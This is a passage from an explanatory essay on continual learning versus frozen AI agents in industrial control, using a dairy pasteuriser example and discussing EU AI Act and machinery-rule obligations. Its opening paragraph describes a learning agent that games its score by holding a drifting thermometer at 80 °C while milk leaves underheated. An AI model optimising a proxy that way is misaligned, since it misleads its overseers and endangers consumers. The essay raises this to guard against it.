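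Continued learning can also make the effect of a sensor fault worse. Suppose the agent estimates the temperature from steam use, averages this estimate with the thermometer reading, and holds the average at 80 °C. When the thermometer starts reading two degrees high, the product leaves at 79 °C, because the reading of 81 and the estimate of 79 average to 80. Now suppose the agent keeps learning and scores higher the closer the thermometer reading is to 80 °C. It will learn to ignore the estimate and hold the reading at 80 °C, which earns a perfect score even though the product leaves at 78 °C.

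Behdin and colleagues accept that a degrading sensor can spoil the learning signal, and limit their claim to cases where the signal is trustworthy. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to the dairy as long as its agent's score comes from the drifting thermometer. It could apply if the score came from laboratory results, though these arrive days later.

A learning agent may also forget rare conditions. The method by Störck and colleagues is designed to fade estimates for states that the controller no longer visits. Suppose the dairy used its simplest version with 10,000 possible states, fading one state's estimate every five seconds, day and night. Each estimate would fade a little about every 14 hours. At the rate used in several of their tests, the agent would lose half of what it had learned about eggnog after four weeks without eggnog, and nearly all of it after eight months. It would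 then have to relearn eggnog on the first batches of the autumn. The engineers could prevent this by keeping old eggnog records and retraining the agent on them, as the growing window did with old batches at Merck.

The case for freezing also has a weakness, because the test evidence depends on the operating conditions as well as the agent. If the steam valve wears beyond the range that engineers tested, the evidence no longer applies, even though the agent is the same. Behdin and colleagues conclude that fixed policies are not a safer alternative, since they either degrade or need people to intervene, and both carry risks. A safety engineer could reply that a plant outside its tested conditions should slow down or stop instead of letting an agent experiment. That is reasonable if it happens once a year, but a plant that left its tested conditions every week would lose too much production.

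### Compromises

Engineers can keep the agent fixed between scheduled updates and test each new version before release. The main cost is delay. Let a be the number of weeks needed to train, test and approve a version, h the number of weeks between releases, and g the weekly growth in error of an outdated agent. A version is already a weeks out of date when it enters service and a + h weeks out of date when the next one replaces it. If the error grows steadily, the average extra error is:

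$$g\left(a+\frac{h}{2}\right)$$

With four weeks for approval and a release every 12 weeks, the average extra error is 10g, where g is the error added each week. Valve wear that adds 0.05 percentage points a week would raise the error by 0.5 points on average, which the dairy might accept. A raw material that changed fast enough to add one point a week would raise it by 10 points. More frequent releases would reduce that, but the average extra error could not fall below 4 points unless approval became faster.

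A second option is to approve a range of changes in advance. For example, the dairy's agent could adjust its assumption about how much steam the valve passes by up to 15%. Engineers would test the agent at both ends of that range and several points in between before using it. If the adjustment reached its limit, the agent would stop adapting and request maintenance. This approach suits gradual wear, because engineers can predict its direction and rough size. Testing is harder when the agent can adjust several quantities, because the number of combinations multiplies. Medical regulators use a similar approach. Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use AI.

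An agent can also learn freely inside limits that a separate, fixed program enforces. This approach suits changes that are too fast or unpredictable to test in advance, as long as a bad decision within the limits costs only money. Like any safety system, the program needs its own sensor. In the example above, a minimum of 80 °C would have stopped the agent only if the program read the second thermometer.

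Finally, engineers can leave the agent unchanged and repair the plant. Recalibrating a thermometer or washing the plates returns the plant to the conditions the original tests covered, so the agent needs no new assessment. This is usually the best choice for sensor drift, since the agent's decisions were right for accurate readings.

| Change | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Recalibrate or replace the sensor |
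| Deposits on the plates | Clean them, and let ordinary feedback compensate until then |
| Slow valve wear | Allow adjustments within an approved range until the valve can be replaced |
| Seasonal product mix | Use one tested version that receives the product code and has learned from every season |
| New product or supplier | Release a tested update, with operators in control until it is ready |
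| New goal | Change the scoring first, then test an updated agent against it |

### The EU AI Act

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

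Many industrial agents will probably fall outside these rules. In industry, the classification mostly depends on whether an agent is a safety component, meaning that its purpose is to prevent harm to people or property, or that its failure would endanger them. The 2026 regulation excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, automation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi, with separate alarms and interlocks, would probably not count as a safety component if it ran in Europe, and neither would an agent that only drafts work orders for ordinary equipment.

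Utilities are more likely to be affected. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, so the 2027 date applies to them. Dividing a task among several agents may not avoid the rules, because the Commission's draft guidelines also cover linked agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

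For agents that do count as high-risk, the Act has separate rules on performance, monitoring and modification. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions must state its accuracy. It must also be as resilient as possible to faults in its surroundings, which would include a drifting sensor. The article sets no limit on how far accuracy may fall. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

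The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider, usually the supplier, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Plants that use the system may supply the data. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that makes a "substantial modification" to a system must put it through a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 128* describes such a modification as a change that may affect compliance, such as new software architecture, or a change of purpose. *Article 43* exempts changes in a system that keeps learning if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act therefore permits continual learning within an approved range, but open-ended learning doesn't get this exemption.

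The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could plausibly include a language-model agent that rewrites its own notes. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of companies that adopted the Act early complains that the law's definition of substantial modification is also vague. The article is mainly about general-purpose models, but a factory that retrains an agent would face the same uncertainty.

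A frozen agent normally has no modification to assess, even when the plant around it changes. The duties to monitor the agent and keep its performance consistent still apply, so its provider must still deal with drift. A dairy that substantially modified a supplier's high-risk agent could become its legal provider. Under the 2026 regulation, the original supplier would then normally have to give the dairy documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

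Under the transition rules, a high-risk system already in use when the requirements start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company might therefore put off an update that would make an old agent safer, because the update could bring the agent under the full rules.

### Machinery rules, standards and guidance

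The EU's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. This would include a learned system that stops a robot when a person comes too close, but not normally an agent that only schedules the robot's work.

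Freezing such a component may not exempt it from the outside assessment. Intertek (2025) interprets "self-evolving" to include behaviour that a system learned before deployment, even if it no longer learns. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it benefits from a broad interpretation. A court or the Commission could interpret the term more narrowly.

The 2026 regulation also removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including ones on accuracy and monitoring, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, expects that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 43, which contains the exemption for planned learning, so a manufacturer of a safety component that keeps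 learning can't assume that the exemption will apply to machinery.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, covers electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries. It requires engineers to analyse the effects of a modification before making it and to repeat the affected safety work. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how to use AI in or alongside safety functions but sets no binding requirements. These documents matter most for an agent that performs a safety function or could interfere with one.

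In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and meant for operators of critical infrastructure, so it covers a wider range of agents than the rules on safety components. It treats model drift as a risk and recommends human oversight and fail-safe arrangements.

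### Facts that could settle the disagreement

Each plant can measure the speed of change by replaying old records, as at Merck, to estimate how quickly an outdated agent's error grows. If the dairy can tolerate two extra percentage points of error and the error grows by 0.05 points a week, a version stays acceptable for 40 weeks. With four weeks for approval and 12 between releases, a version is never more than 16 weeks out of date, so scheduled updates are enough. If the error grows by one point a week, a version is acceptable for only two weeks, which is less time than it takes to approve the next one.

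If engineers could approve a new version in an hour by running automated tests on an accurate simulator, they could update a frozen agent often enough to get almost all the benefits of continual learning while using only tested versions. This depends on how closely the simulator matches the real plant as equipment wears, which engineers can check by comparing its predictions with new measurements.

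The two sides also make different assumptions about how well the agent's score reflects whether batches are properly heated. The dairy could test this by comparing the score with laboratory results over several months. If the score stayed high while the laboratory found more underheated batches, further learning from that score would be harmful. If the score rose and fell with the laboratory results, the case for learning would be stronger, at least for the kinds of change that occurred in those months.

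The harm a mistake can do also matters. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from Cursor, and the system learns from the rejection. The dairy can tolerate some mistakes if a reliable valve returns underheated milk to the heater, because each mistake then wastes only steam and time.
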